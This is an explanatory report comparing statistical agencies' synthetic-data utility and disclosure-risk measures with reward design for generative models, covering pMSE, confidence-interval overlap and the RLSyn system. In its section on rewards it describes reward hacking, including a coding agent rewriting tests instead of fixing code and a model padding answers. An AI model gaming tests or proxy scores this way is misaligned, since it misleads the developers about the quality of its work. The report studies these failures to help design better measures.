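# Designing rewards for generative models: lessons from statistical agencies' synthetic data

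## What agencies use synthetic data for, and how this resembles reward design

Synthetic data are artificial records drawn from a statistical model of real ones. A statistical agency fits the model to census returns, survey answers or tax files that it has promised to keep secret, then publishes the records it draws. *30 Years of Synthetic Data* (Drechsler and Haensch, 2024) reports that the US Federal Reserve Board was the first agency to do this, in 1997, for part of a survey of household finances. Agencies in Europe, Canada and New Zealand have since followed. Every such release raises two questions that agencies have spent decades quantifying: whether the artificial records lead users to the same results as the real ones would have, and how much they reveal about real people.

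People who train generative AI models have a similar job. They cannot fully specify what they want from a model, so they define a score, called the reward, and train the model to raise it. This training can make the model worse in ways the score doesn't measure.

### Why agencies do not publish the records themselves

Statistical agencies exist to publish from the data they collect, but the law limits what they can release. *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) gives the example of Title 13 of the US Code, which forbids the Census Bureau to disseminate any product from which someone could derive specific information about a particular respondent. Agencies also have a practical reason to protect respondents, because people who doubt the promise of secrecy answer badly or not at all.

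Deleting names and social security numbers from an agency's file does not prevent re-identification. Voter lists and marketing databases contain names along with some of the same attributes as the agency's file, so anyone who has both can match records on those attributes and restore the names. Duncan and colleagues report that such attempts often succeed. According to *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023), the US federal statistical system has accepted since 1978 that any public release from a confidential source carries some risk.

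The older protections alter the file before release. Suppression withholds the values or table cells that would identify someone. Coarsening replaces exact values with ranges, such as $5,000 income bands. Swapping exchanges some attributes between pairs of records, so nobody can be certain that a given record is unaltered.

All of them make the data less useful. A researcher who needs individual incomes can't use a table of income bands. *Data Swapping as a Decision Problem* (Gomatam, Karr and Sanil, 2005) points out that swapping distorts every relationship between a swapped attribute and an unswapped one. Drechsler and Haensch also judge that swapping, suppression and top-coding (capping extreme values) no longer give enough protection, now that computing power is cheap and so much personal data is public or for sale.

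### The proposals of 1993

In 1993, the statistician Donald Rubin suggested a different approach based on multiple imputation, a method he had developed for handling unanswered survey questions. It fills in each missing answer several times with plausible values drawn from a model, and the spread among those values shows how uncertain they are. Rubin proposed treating the answers of everyone the survey had not sampled as missing too. The agency would impute answers for the whole population several times and release random samples from the results. Such files are fully synthetic and need not contain any original answers.

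In the same year, Roderick Little proposed that agencies replace only the values that are sensitive or would help someone identify a respondent, and publish the rest unchanged. The result is called partially synthetic data. An agency might synthesise only the incomes above some threshold, or almost all the values in the dataset.

Full synthesis protects respondents better, but every relationship in the released file is only as accurate as the model that produced it. Surveys can be hard to model because they may have hundreds of variables with logical constraints between them. Partial synthesis relies less on the model, but it leaves true values in the file, and each released record still corresponds to one real respondent. In practice, most producers of "fully synthetic" data skip Rubin's imaginary population and replace the values of every variable in the original sample, which Drechsler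 and Haensch describe as an extreme case of partial synthesis.

Statisticians took another ten years to work out how a user should analyse several synthetic copies at once. The rules for partially synthetic data came from Reiter (2003). The user runs the analysis on each of *m* copies and averages the estimates. The variance of that average is ū + b/m, where ū is the average of the variances computed from each copy and b is the variance of the estimates between copies. The b/m term is the variance added by drawing the values from a model.

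How does one draw a whole record? Most early applications did it one variable at a time, a method that goes by the name of sequential synthesis. It rests on an identity that holds for any joint distribution. With three variables it reads:

p(age, education, income) = p(age) × p(education | age) × p(income | age, education)

The synthesiser (the model or procedure that produces the records) first draws an age, say 34, from the distribution of ages. It then draws an education for a 34-year-old, say a university degree, from a model of education given age that the agency has fitted to the original data. Finally, it draws an income from a model that takes both age and education as inputs, so the income is plausible for a 34-year-old graduate. The synthesiser repeats these steps for each record the agency wants. Each step can use a different kind of model, such as a linear regression for one variable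 and a decision tree for the next.

The identity is exact, but the fitted models are approximate. Suppose the agency leaves education out of the income model. Ages, degrees and incomes may each still occur about as often as they should, but the synthetic data will keep only the part of the relationship between education and income that age explains. A user who estimates how much more people with degrees earn will get a wrong answer, and could not tell from the file alone. For this reason, the general recommendation, as Drechsler and Haensch report, is to condition on as many variables as possible.

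Agencies make synthetic data for quite different purposes. The Census Bureau's SIPP Synthetic Beta, a linked survey and administrative file with more than 600 variables, is meant for research. Statistics New Zealand made synthetic files for teaching. Researchers who apply to use the Scottish Longitudinal Study, which links census answers to health records, can ask for a synthetic file with only the variables they need. They can write their code on this file and then run the code on the real data. A set of synthetic European income files, from a 2015 effort led by Statistics Netherlands, is only for training and writing code, with no promise that inferences from it will be valid.

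A working paper from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ranks such files on a six-level scale. A file at the lowest level copies only the names and types of the variables, and has no analytical value and no disclosure risk. The highest level is a "replica" that preserves joint distributions down to small areas. It has high analytical value and extremely high disclosure risk, and would probably never leave a secure facility. ONS would use the word "synthetic" only for the lowest two levels, arguing that the public expects synthetic data to be harmless. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026), from Statistics Netherlands, instead uses the word only for data from a model estimated on individual real records, which excludes those two levels. This report follows the Dutch definition.

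### Utility, disclosure risk and the map between them

*Utility* is how well synthetic data serve the analyses for which people would otherwise use the original data. *Disclosure risk* is the chance that a release lets someone learn confidential facts about a person or business. Putting a number on either requires choosing a way to measure it. *A review of synthetic data terminology for privacy preserving use cases* (Frayling, Bharat and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes separate definitions for utility and for a utility measure. The same distinction matters in reward design, where most problems come from treating a measure as if it were the quality it is meant to measure.

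Once an agency has chosen its two measures, it can plot each candidate release as a point on a chart with utility on one axis and disclosure risk on the other. Duncan and colleagues call this chart the R-U confidentiality map. If the agency varies one setting of its method, such as the amount of random noise it adds, the points trace out a curve.

Duncan and colleagues' first example reuses an experiment by Kim and Winkler on 64,998 records from the 1993 Annual Housing Survey. Kim and Winkler added noise to the file and then tried to re-identify 771 records with unusual combinations of attributes. Risk is the share of the 771 that they matched correctly. Utility is 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the amount of noise relative to the natural variation in the data, so it tracks how precisely a user could estimate an average. As λ² rises from 0.0049 to 0.2333, utility falls from nearly 1 to about 0.81,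 and at λ² = 9 it is 0.1. Over that whole range, the share of correct matches stays between 10 and 17 per cent. Duncan and colleagues conclude that there is little point in going beyond a λ² of about 0.2, since more noise makes the file much less useful and adds hardly any protection. The test was harsh, because the imagined attacker held the original file and the targets were unusually easy to pick out.

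A second example shows how much the map depends on what the attacker knows. An agency has a sample of *n* values with variance σ² and adds noise with variance λ² to each. For a user who estimates the mean, the utility is the reciprocal of the expected squared error, n/(σ² + λ²). For an attacker who knows which record belongs to the target, the only error is the noise, so the risk, defined the same way, is 1/λ², which is infinite if no noise is added. In the numerical illustration, the agency tolerates a risk of at most 5, so it adds noise with variance 0.21, and the utility is then 165. If the attacker cannot tell which record is the target's, the risk is under the limit even without noise, so the agency does not need to add any.

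Gomatam and colleagues use the same kind of chart to narrow the options. An agency can rule out any release that has both higher risk and lower utility than another. The remaining releases form the risk–utility frontier, which is usually a small part of the original set. Along the frontier, releases with higher utility also have higher risk.

Machine-learning synthesisers show the same trade-off between quality and privacy. *Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) compares several of them by the quality of their output and by how well an attacker can tell whether a given person's record was in the original data. PATE-GAN had the worst quality and was the hardest to attack, with the attacker scoring about 0.518 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It works under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the output.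 The three generators with the best quality leaked the most about whose records were in the original data.

### Rewards and reward hacking

A generative model is a program that has learned a probability distribution from examples and can draw new examples from it. Synthesisers and language models are both generative models. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data*, treat synthesis as this kind of learning problem. A language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a distribution that depends on the pieces before it. This follows the same three-variable scheme, with words in place of age, education and income.

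A model trained only to imitate will imitate bad examples as well as good ones, so developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning. In each cycle, the model produces an output and a scoring procedure gives it a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward outputs less probable. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, or from a program that runs tests on code or checks the final answer to a mathematics problem.

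In each of these cases, the number is a stand-in for what the developer cares about. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy used in training. Reward hacking means raising r̃ while r* stays the same or gets worse. For example, if the people who compared answers tended to prefer long ones, the model learns to pad its answers. A coding agent may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. The model doesn't need to intend any of this, because training makes any behavior that scored well more likely, regardless of why it scored well.

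Wang and colleagues describe how proxy rewards typically fail. Early in training, high rewards go with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare when the developers built the score, and for these outputs high rewards no longer go with quality. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

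### Where the two problems match, and where they part

The original data correspond to the behaviour a developer wants from a model. A utility measure corresponds to the reward, since both are computable substitutes for a kind of usefulness that nobody can compute. Disclosure corresponds to an unwanted side effect, a harm that the main score does not measure and that may grow as the score improves. This comparison is this report's own. *Unraveling the Regimes of Synthetic Data Metrics* (Ravn, Galanos and colleagues, 2025) makes the related argument that the dominant metrics for synthetic data obscure other concerns. It cites a review in which 95 per cent of studies evaluated utility, but only 46 per cent of those that offered synthetic data as a privacy measure evaluated privacy.

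If a utility measure were the only reward, the top-scoring release could be an exact copy of the confidential file, which the agency must never release. Many utility measures score how similar two files are. One of them, pMSE, is at its best when a classifier cannot tell synthetic records from original ones, and an exact copy meets that condition perfectly. Privacy rules can be gamed in a similar way. The k-anonymity rule requires every record in a file to match at least k − 1 others, and Cormode and colleagues note that a synthesiser can satisfy it by outputting each true record k times.

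An agency holds the original data, so it can run any analysis on both the original and synthetic files and see how much the results differ. Reward designers seldom have a dataset of ideal behaviour to compare with a language model's output.

The more serious difference is how strongly anyone optimises the score. Agencies have mostly used their measures to choose among a few candidates. Gomatam and colleagues compared 24 releases in one exercise, one for each combination of eight attributes and three swap rates, and 108 in another. Those releases were swapped files, and choices between synthesisers have involved even fewer candidates. A study that Drechsler and Haensch cite compared a few machine-learning methods and found that decision trees preserved the original information best.

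This leaves little room for exploiting a flawed measure, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the measure scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error. On average, the top scorer among 24 candidates is then overrated by about two standard deviations of that error, and the top scorer among 108 by about two and a half. The overrating grows slowly because the pool is fixed and nobody built the candidates to score well.

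Reinforcement learning has no fixed pool of candidates, because each update uses the score to change what the model produces next. A run may make many thousands of updates, and by the end the model can produce outputs that no sensible person would have proposed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) make the general point in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that how much these failures matter depends on how strongly the proxy is optimised. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the effect across a wide range of environments. So a utility measure's success at agencies is good reason to trust it to rank honest attempts, but much weaker reason to trust it when a model is optimised against it.

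That limit applies to agencies' habits more than to synthetic data itself. Generative adversarial networks, which computer scientists have adapted to tabular records over the past decade, already train a generator to produce records that a classifier, called the discriminator, can't tell from original ones. Two recent systems use discriminators to supply a reward. RLSyn, the method in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), treats the synthesiser as a policy that writes patient records and takes its reward from a discriminator. *DISCO-TAB* (2026) does much the same for clinical tables, with discriminators that evaluate the output at four levels, from the token to the whole row. Its training carries no formal privacy guarantee, and the evidence that it protects patients comes from audits of the synthetic records.

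## Measuring overall resemblance with a discriminator

An agency rarely knows what analyses people will run on a synthetic file, so it can't check them all in advance. It can instead check *general utility*, which is how similar the whole synthetic distribution is to the original. The usual tool is a discriminator, a model trained to tell synthetic records from original ones. If it does little better than guessing, the two files are alike in the ways it can detect.

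Statisticians were using this test before generative adversarial networks existed. Woo and colleagues proposed it in 2009 for files that an agency had altered by swapping values or adding noise. Snoke, Raab and colleagues adapted it to synthetic data in *General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (2017) and built it into synthpop, a free software package for making such data. Most agencies' staff now encounter the test in this version.

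### How to calculate pMSE

The measure is the propensity score mean squared error, or pMSE. A propensity score is the predicted probability that a record belongs to a particular group, in this case the synthetic file. The calculation has five steps:

1. Stack the n₁ original records and the n₂ synthetic records into one file of N records.
2. Add a column that is 0 for original records and 1 for synthetic ones.
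3. Fit a model, such as a logistic regression, that predicts this column from all the others.
4. Use the model to compute each record's probability p̂ᵢ of being synthetic.
5. Average the squared gap between these probabilities and c = n₂/N, the synthetic share of the stacked file.

As a formula:

pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

When the two files are equal in size, c is 0.5. If nothing in the data separates the files, every record gets a probability of 0.5 and the pMSE is 0, the best possible score. If the model identifies every record with certainty, the probabilities are all 0 or 1 and the pMSE is 0.25, its maximum.

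### What score a correct synthesiser gets

Even a perfect synthesiser will not score 0. Its records are random draws, so their averages differ a little from the original averages, and the classifier will fit some of these accidental differences. The more parameters it has, the more of them it fits. Snoke and colleagues worked out how large this effect is for a logistic regression with k parameters, counting the intercept. If the agency draws the synthetic data from the correct model, fitted to the original data, and the files are equal in size, then:

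expected pMSE = (k − 1)/(8N)

The derivation assumes that all the predicted probabilities are close to c. The pMSE is then approximately the squared distance between the average values of the predictors in the two files, scaled by how much those predictors vary. Under a correct model, each synthetic average scatters around the original average by a known amount. The sum of k − 1 such squared deviations follows a scaled chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The scaled distribution has the mean given above and a standard deviation of √(2(k − 1))/(8N).

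Suppose an agency stacks 10,000 original and 10,000 synthetic records and fits a logistic regression with 41 parameters. The expected pMSE is 40/160,000, or 0.00025. If the observed pMSE is 0.0015, the pMSE ratio is 0.0015/0.00025 = 6. The observed pMSE is also about 22 standard deviations above its expected value. Snoke and colleagues think the ratio is more useful, because no model of real data is exactly correct and counting standard deviations makes small differences look alarming.

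The benchmark is strict enough that even a second real survey, of 10,000 new people from the same population, would have a ratio of about 2. It treats the original file as fixed, so only the synthetic averages are random. With a second survey, the averages of both files would vary around the population's averages. This would double the variance of the gap between them and double the expected pMSE to 0.0005. Synthetic data from the correct model should be closer to the original file than a second survey would be, because the model was fitted to that file, including its chance features.

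Snoke and colleagues checked the formula on simulated data with ten normally distributed variables and 5,000 records. When the synthesiser used the correct model, the average ratio stayed between 0.99 and 1.02. When it ignored all correlations between the variables, the ratio was 21 for true correlations of 0.1 and 105 for true correlations of 0.5.

In practice, synthetic files seldom have a ratio close to 1. Based on experience with many such files, Raab (2022) suggests in *Utility and Disclosure Risk for Differentially Private Synthetic Categorical Data* that those with a ratio below 10 give results that agree well with the original data, and that those below 30 are generally usable. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021) are stricter in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*. They calculate a ratio for each variable and each pair of variables, and advise staff to keep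 improving the synthesis until all the ratios are below 10, "or better still below 3".

Both rules should account for the size of the file, but neither does. In the worked example, about 0.00125 of the observed pMSE comes from a real flaw in the synthesiser and 0.00025 from chance. With ten times as many records, the flaw would still contribute about 0.00125, but the benchmark would fall to 0.000025. The ratio would then be about 51, and the synthesiser would be classed as unusable instead of useful only because the agency had more data.

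A single ratio also doesn't show what to fix, so Raab and colleagues break it down by variable. In their example, a survey file with ten variables, the ratio was 53 for body weight and near 1 for most of the others. A plot showed that the synthesiser had produced too many missing weights. Moving weight earlier in the sequence of variables reduced its ratio to 0.3.

### Why zero is the wrong target

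An exact copy of the original file, which an agency must never release, has a pMSE of 0. Training a model to minimise pMSE therefore rewards memorisation, and once the ratio is below 1, any further reduction comes from reproducing chance features of the original sample.

So it makes more sense to aim for a specific ratio than to minimize it. A reward could be highest when the ratio is 1 and fall on either side, which would remove the incentive to copy the file exactly.

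It would not make the release safe, though. Suppose someone draws 10,000 records at random, with replacement, from the original 10,000. The averages of the new file scatter around the original averages exactly as the formula assumes, so the expected ratio is 1. Yet every record in the file belongs to a real person, and about 63 per cent of the people in the original data appear at least once. No value of the pMSE can rule this out, because it compares distributions without tracking where the records came from, so disclosure risk has to be measured separately.

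### The score depends on the discriminator

A logistic regression compares only the averages of its predictors. If the predictors are single variables, it cannot detect a lost relationship between two of them. Snoke and colleagues showed how much this matters using 8,721 records from the 2013 Scottish Health Survey. They made one synthetic file with regression models, one with decision trees, and one by sampling each variable separately, which destroys every relationship between variables. They then calculated the pMSE ratio with three discriminators.

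| Discriminator | Regression synthesis | Tree synthesis | Separate sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, single variables only | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Logistic, with pairs of variables | 1.05 | 2.33 | 18.5 |
| Decision tree | 1.01 | 0.93 | 2.47 |

The useless third file looks nearly as good as the others when the discriminator uses only single variables, but adding pairs of variables shows how poor it is. The decision tree also ranks it last, but the file's ratio under the tree would pass the strictest rule of thumb.

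In a second test, on 40,857 household records from the 1901 census of Scotland, the discriminators ranked the synthetic files differently. One synthesiser assumed that household counts follow a normal distribution and produced negative numbers of lodgers and rooms. With logistic regression, its file had a ratio of 11, much better than the 67 for a file made by transforming the variables first. With the decision tree, the file with negative counts did worse, at 34 compared with 11. Snoke and colleagues say that impossible values should disqualify a file immediately, and that staff should always compare the distributions of single variables as well.

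Trees have weaknesses too. A tree grown until it isolates every record has a pMSE of 0.25 whether the synthetic file is good or bad. The benchmark also rises, to as much as 0.125, so the ratio can't exceed 2. A tree that never splits gives every record a probability of 0.5, so any file gets a perfect score. Even a sensibly sized tree puts the ratio on a different scale from logistic regression, so a threshold means little unless the discriminator is specified. In the simulations with ten variables, the synthesiser that ignored correlations of 0.9 had a ratio of 158 with the logistic regression and 9 with the tree. With the tree, a file that had lost all of those correlations would pass a "below 10" rule.

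Others have found the same sensitivity. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* (2019), which evaluated entries to a US government competition, notes that changing the complexity of the tree changes the utility values. Drechsler (2022) was more critical, finding that the score depends heavily on how the analyst specifies the discriminator and sometimes does not reflect even obvious differences in quality between synthesisers.

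Replacing the formula doesn't help much. Raab and colleagues compared pMSE with several other measures of the differences between the files, such as the percentage of records the classifier labels correctly. Across 120 three-way tables, nearly all of these measures correlated above 0.9 with one another. They conclude that the choice of classifier matters more than the choice of measure.

*What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) compared three classifiers on the output of six generators for eleven datasets. A tuned version of XGBoost detected synthetic records most consistently, ahead of logistic regression and random forests. XGBoost builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. *XGenBoost* (2026) is an example of careful practice. It tries 32 settings of the classifier, picks the best on one set of records, and calculates the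 final score on another. Testing on separate records also means that memorising doesn't raise a classifier's score. But weak discriminators are still in use. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (September 2026) presents a new generator and supports its realism partly with a detection score from a logistic regression.

A weak discriminator does more harm as a reward than as a measure, because the generator will learn to produce flaws that the discriminator can't detect. This may have happened in *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), which trained its generator against a discriminator that had learned from a group of logistic regressions. Of the several kinds of prediction model then trained on the synthetic data, logistic regression did best on average and decision trees did worst. The researchers suggest that the generator preserved linear relationships better than more complicated ones because the logistic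 regressions could detect them better. They say the cause could also be that trees are more prone to fit small artefacts in synthetic columns, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Estimating the density ratio directly

A discriminator's probabilities carry more information than their average squared gap. With files of equal size, a perfectly fitted probability p̂ satisfies

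(1 − p̂)/p̂ = r(x) = (density of original data at x)/(density of synthetic data at x)

A ratio r(x) of 3 means records like x are three times as common in the original file as in the synthetic one. If the two distributions are identical, r(x) is 1 everywhere. Some statisticians therefore skip the classifier and estimate r directly.

This sounds impossible, since nobody knows either density. The trick is in the choice of error to minimise. Let g be the estimate of r. The average of (g − r)² over synthetic records contains the term g × r, and weighting synthetic records by r turns them into original ones, so the average of g × r over synthetic records equals the average of g over original records. Minimising the squared error is then the same as minimising

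½ × (average of g² over synthetic records) − (average of g over original records)

The analyst can compute both averages from the files. They can also calculate this quantity on records kept out of the fitting and choose the settings of g that minimise it, which replaces some of the judgement needed to specify a propensity model. A summary of how far g is from 1 then gives an overall score, and the individual values of g show which kinds of record the synthesiser produces too often or too rarely.

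The method still requires someone to choose the family of functions that g may come from, and the score will not reflect a difference that no function in the family can represent. An exact copy of the real data still gets a perfect score.

### RLSyn: the discriminator's output as a reward

*A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* describes RLSyn, a system that takes its reward from a discriminator. Its generator is a neural network that starts from random noise and outputs a mean and a variance for each continuous column and a probability for each yes/no column. Drawing from these distributions produces one complete patient record.

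In each round of training, the generator produces a batch of records, and the discriminator gives each one a reward between 0 and 1 that is high if the record looks original. The generator also predicts this reward, and the actual reward minus the prediction is called the advantage. A standard training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes records with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. It also limits how far the probability of any record can usefully move in one round. The discriminator then trains again on a fresh mix of original and synthetic records before the next round.

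In an ordinary generative adversarial network, the training algorithm works backwards through the discriminator to calculate how to change each value to make the record more convincing. RLSyn's generator gets only the discriminator's score, just as a language model trained with a reward model gets only the reward model's score.

The researchers tested RLSyn on two medical datasets. One has 180,746 hospital stays and 1,486 columns, and comes from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital. The other has 4,537 person-days and 108 columns, and comes from a diabetes study called AI-READI. They compared RLSyn with EMR-WGAN, a generative adversarial network, and EHRDiff, a diffusion model, which generates records by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

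One test trained a classifier on synthetic patients and scored its predictions about real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the hospital data, where the classifier predicted death within a year, the scores were 0.902 for RLSyn, 0.906 for EHRDiff and 0.764 for EMR-WGAN. On the smaller dataset, where it identified type 2 diabetes, they were 0.873, 0.871 and 0.747. RLSyn also leaked less about whose records were in the training data than EHRDiff did on the smaller dataset, where an attack designed to identify those people scored 0.544 against RLSyn and 0.601 against EHRDiff.

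These are good results for an unusual method, with two qualifications. The researchers chose most of the generators' settings by maximising the same prediction score that they then reported, so that score is not an independent check. RLSyn was also clearly worse than EHRDiff at preserving correlations between columns, with an average error of 8.9 against 7.8 on the hospital data and 0.75 against 0.43 on the diabetes data. A reader who looked only at the prediction scores would conclude that the two were equally good.

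### Scoring records and scoring whole files

RLSyn's discriminator scores one record at a time, whereas pMSE is a property of the whole file. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2017), in *Guidelines for Producing Useful Synthetic Data*, make this easy to see for categorical data. If a table has yᵢ original and sᵢ synthetic records in cell i, and the files are equal in size, then

pMSE = (1/8N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)² / ((sᵢ + yᵢ)/2)

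The formula uses only counts, so whether a record improves the file depends on the other records in it. For example, adding a retired person improves the file if it has too few retired people and harms it if it has too many.

In an invented example, the original file has 100 adults, of whom 60 are employed, 30 retired and 10 students. The current synthetic file has 50, 35 and 15. A discriminator fitted to these counts gives an employed record a probability of 60/110, or 0.545, of being original, a retired record 0.462 and a student record 0.4. If these probabilities are the rewards and stay fixed, the generator's best strategy is to make everyone employed, as the second row of the table shows.

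| Synthetic file | Employed | Retired | Students | Average reward | pMSE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.494 | 2.3 |
| Highest reward | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.545 | 50 |
| With entropy term, β = 0.1 | 60 | 26 | 14 | 0.503 | 0.95 |
| With entropy term, β = 1 | 36 | 33 | 31 | 0.473 | 17 |

The average reward goes up by a tenth while the file becomes worthless, even though every record in it is realistic. Researchers who work on adversarial networks call this mode collapse.

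The most important of RLSyn's three defences is that the discriminator keeps training. Once every synthetic record is employed, an updated discriminator will give employed records a probability of being real of only 60/160, or 0.375, and the reward for producing them falls. Retraining makes the score reflect the composition of the whole file again, but only after a delay, so the generator may swing from overproducing one kind of record to overproducing another. PPO limits the size of each step, which makes the swings smaller.

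The second defence is an entropy term, which adds a bonus, weighted by β, for spreading probability over many different records. With fixed rewards r(x), a generator that maximises the average reward plus β times the entropy produces each kind of record in proportion to exp(r(x)/β). The last two rows of the table apply this formula. At β = 0.1 the file happens to come out very close to the original. At β = 0.01 it would again consist almost entirely of employed people, and at β = 1 the three groups are nearly equal, with three times as many students as the original. The entropy term rewards variety whether or not the original data have it, so the designer has to find the right weight.

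RLSyn's third defence is a mean-matching term, which penalises the squared difference between the average of each continuous column in the synthetic batch and in the original data. This is a true file-level measure, since no single record determines it, but it is weak because a file in which everyone is 45 can have the right average age. The term also ignores relationships between columns, where RLSyn did worse than EHRDiff. Whether this omission contributed to the worse result is unknown, because the researchers did not test the system with individual components removed, and they say they cannot tell which of them matter most.

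Anyone who trains on record-level rewards should at least measure the two kinds of failure separately. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2025) reports a measure of each. Alpha-precision is, roughly, the share of synthetic records that fall in the region where original records are typical. Beta-recall is the share of original records that fall in the typical region of the synthetic data. The all-employed file would do well on alpha-precision and badly on beta-recall.

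Language models are more exposed to this problem than RLSyn. A reward model usually scores one answer at a time, and developers often keep it fixed during a training run, so the reward for an answer doesn't fall when the language model starts giving it to everyone. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting distribution, which works much like the entropy term and also needs a weight. Developers could instead reward a whole batch of outputs using a measure such as the pMSE ratio. The RLSyn paper suggests exploring rewards based on distributional measures, which could remove the need for a discriminator. But a batch of 10,000 records then gets a single number, and the training algorithm has to work out from it which records to make more often.

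## Measuring whether particular analyses give the same answer

A researcher who uses a synthetic file to estimate how much more graduates earn than non-graduates needs only that estimate to be close to what the original data would give. *Specific utility* is how closely the results of a particular analysis on the synthetic file match its results on the original. An agency can measure it by running the same code on both files.

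### Turning a list of uses into tests

Someone first has to decide which analyses to run. *Utility Evaluation* (2026), a chapter of an Urban Institute course, advises agencies to identify the important ones before synthesising any data, by reading the literature and working with data users. The US Census Bureau did something similar for the 2020 census, whose published counts it protected with differential privacy. It released trial versions based on the 2010 census, gathered use cases through a public notice, a workshop and other outreach, and then grouped the uses by the kind of accuracy they need.

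When a government divides a fixed sum among areas by population, each area's share matters more than its exact count. The matching test adds up the absolute errors in the shares. Other uses depend on whether a place's population is above some threshold. An error of 500 people is harmless in a town far above the threshold, but a town just above it can lose its funding, so a sensible test counts the places that end up on the wrong side. Some users need counts by single year of age, which a test on ten-year age bands would not check.

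A common measure for tables of counts is the ratio of counts, which divides the smaller of a cell's original and synthetic counts by the larger. For example, 40 original and 50 synthetic records give 0.8. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* averages these ratios over tables of single variables and of pairs, giving every cell equal weight regardless of size. A cell with one original and two synthetic records gets 0.5, while a cell with 10,000 and 9,000 gets 0.9 despite being wrong by a thousand people. Equal weighting is therefore misleading unless small groups matter to users.

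### Comparing estimates

Researchers usually report an estimate with a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. In 2006, Karr and colleagues proposed measuring how much the intervals from the two files have in common. *Confidence interval overlap* is the length they share, divided by the length of each interval in turn and averaged:

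overlap = ½ × (shared length/original length + shared length/synthetic length)

Suppose the original interval runs from 1 to 3 and the synthetic one from 2 to 5. They share the range from 2 to 3, which is half of the original interval and a third of the synthetic one. The overlap is the average of these two fractions, or 0.42. Identical intervals have an overlap of 1. If there is a gap between the intervals, its size is counted as a negative shared length, so the overlap is negative. *Flow Matching for Tabular Data Synthesis* replaces negative overlaps with zero, so intervals separated by a small gap get the same value as intervals far apart.

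The *standardised difference* is the absolute gap between the original and synthetic estimates, divided by the standard error of the original estimate. If the two estimates' 95 per cent confidence intervals are equally wide, a standardised difference of d gives an interval overlap of 1 − d/3.92, because each interval is 3.92 standard errors wide.

If the agency draws a synthetic file of the original size from the correct model, the synthetic estimate scatters around the original one by about one standard error, so the median standardised difference is 0.67 and the median overlap is 0.83. *Utility Assessment of Synthetic Data Generation Methods* (Khan, Reje and Buchegger, 2022) uses a higher cut-off of 0.9 for a good overlap. A single file drawn from the correct model would miss that cut-off on about 70 per cent of estimates. Averaging the results from several synthetic copies reduces the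 scatter.

### How overlap rewards vagueness

The table below compares four synthetic intervals with the same original interval of 1 to 3.

| Synthetic interval | Overlap | Standardised difference | Width relative to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| −10 to 14 | 0.54 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 to 6 | −0.50 | 5.9 | 1 |
| −1 to 11 | 0.58 | 5.9 | 6 |

The interval from −10 to 14 scores higher than the interval from 2 to 5, even though it is nearly useless because it includes both negative and positive effects. When one interval lies inside the other, the shared length is the whole of the shorter one, so one of the two fractions is 1 and the overlap cannot fall below 0.5. Falsely precise intervals benefit too. A synthetic interval from 2.8 to 3, for example, would score 0.55.

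In the last two rows, the synthetic estimate is 5 and the original estimate is 2. Making the synthetic interval six times wider raises the overlap from −0.50 to 0.58, although the estimates still differ by 3. A synthesiser trained to increase overlap could widen the interval this much by producing one thirty-sixth as many records, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

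Reporting the relative width and the standardised difference alongside the overlap solves this. *Comparative Study of Differentially Private Synthetic Data Algorithms* reports the overlap and the standardised difference, which is enough to detect the bad estimate in the last row. It is not enough for the interval from −10 to 14, because the midpoint of that interval equals the original estimate. The standardised difference is therefore 0, and only the relative width shows the problem.

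*Utility Evaluation* recommends another check, the sign, significance and overlap match. An estimate passes if it has the same sign in both files, is statistically significant in both or in neither, and has overlapping intervals. Only the first row of the table passes. The check works less well when the original result is not significant. If the original interval is −1 to 2, a synthetic interval of −100 to 101 passes.

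### Comparing predictions

Many users want to train a predictor and don't need its coefficients. The usual test for them is to train on synthetic data and test on real data. The analyst sets aside some original records and fits the synthesiser to the rest. They train one predictor on the synthetic file and another of the same kind on the real records that the synthesiser used. Both predictors are scored on the records set aside, and the gap between their scores measures how much predictive performance is lost by using synthetic data. An exact copy of the training records would produce no gap, so this test doesn't discourage copying either.

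The result depends on the predictor. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that academic studies often train a simple classifier for this test, but recommends a model as close as possible to the one that will eventually use the data.

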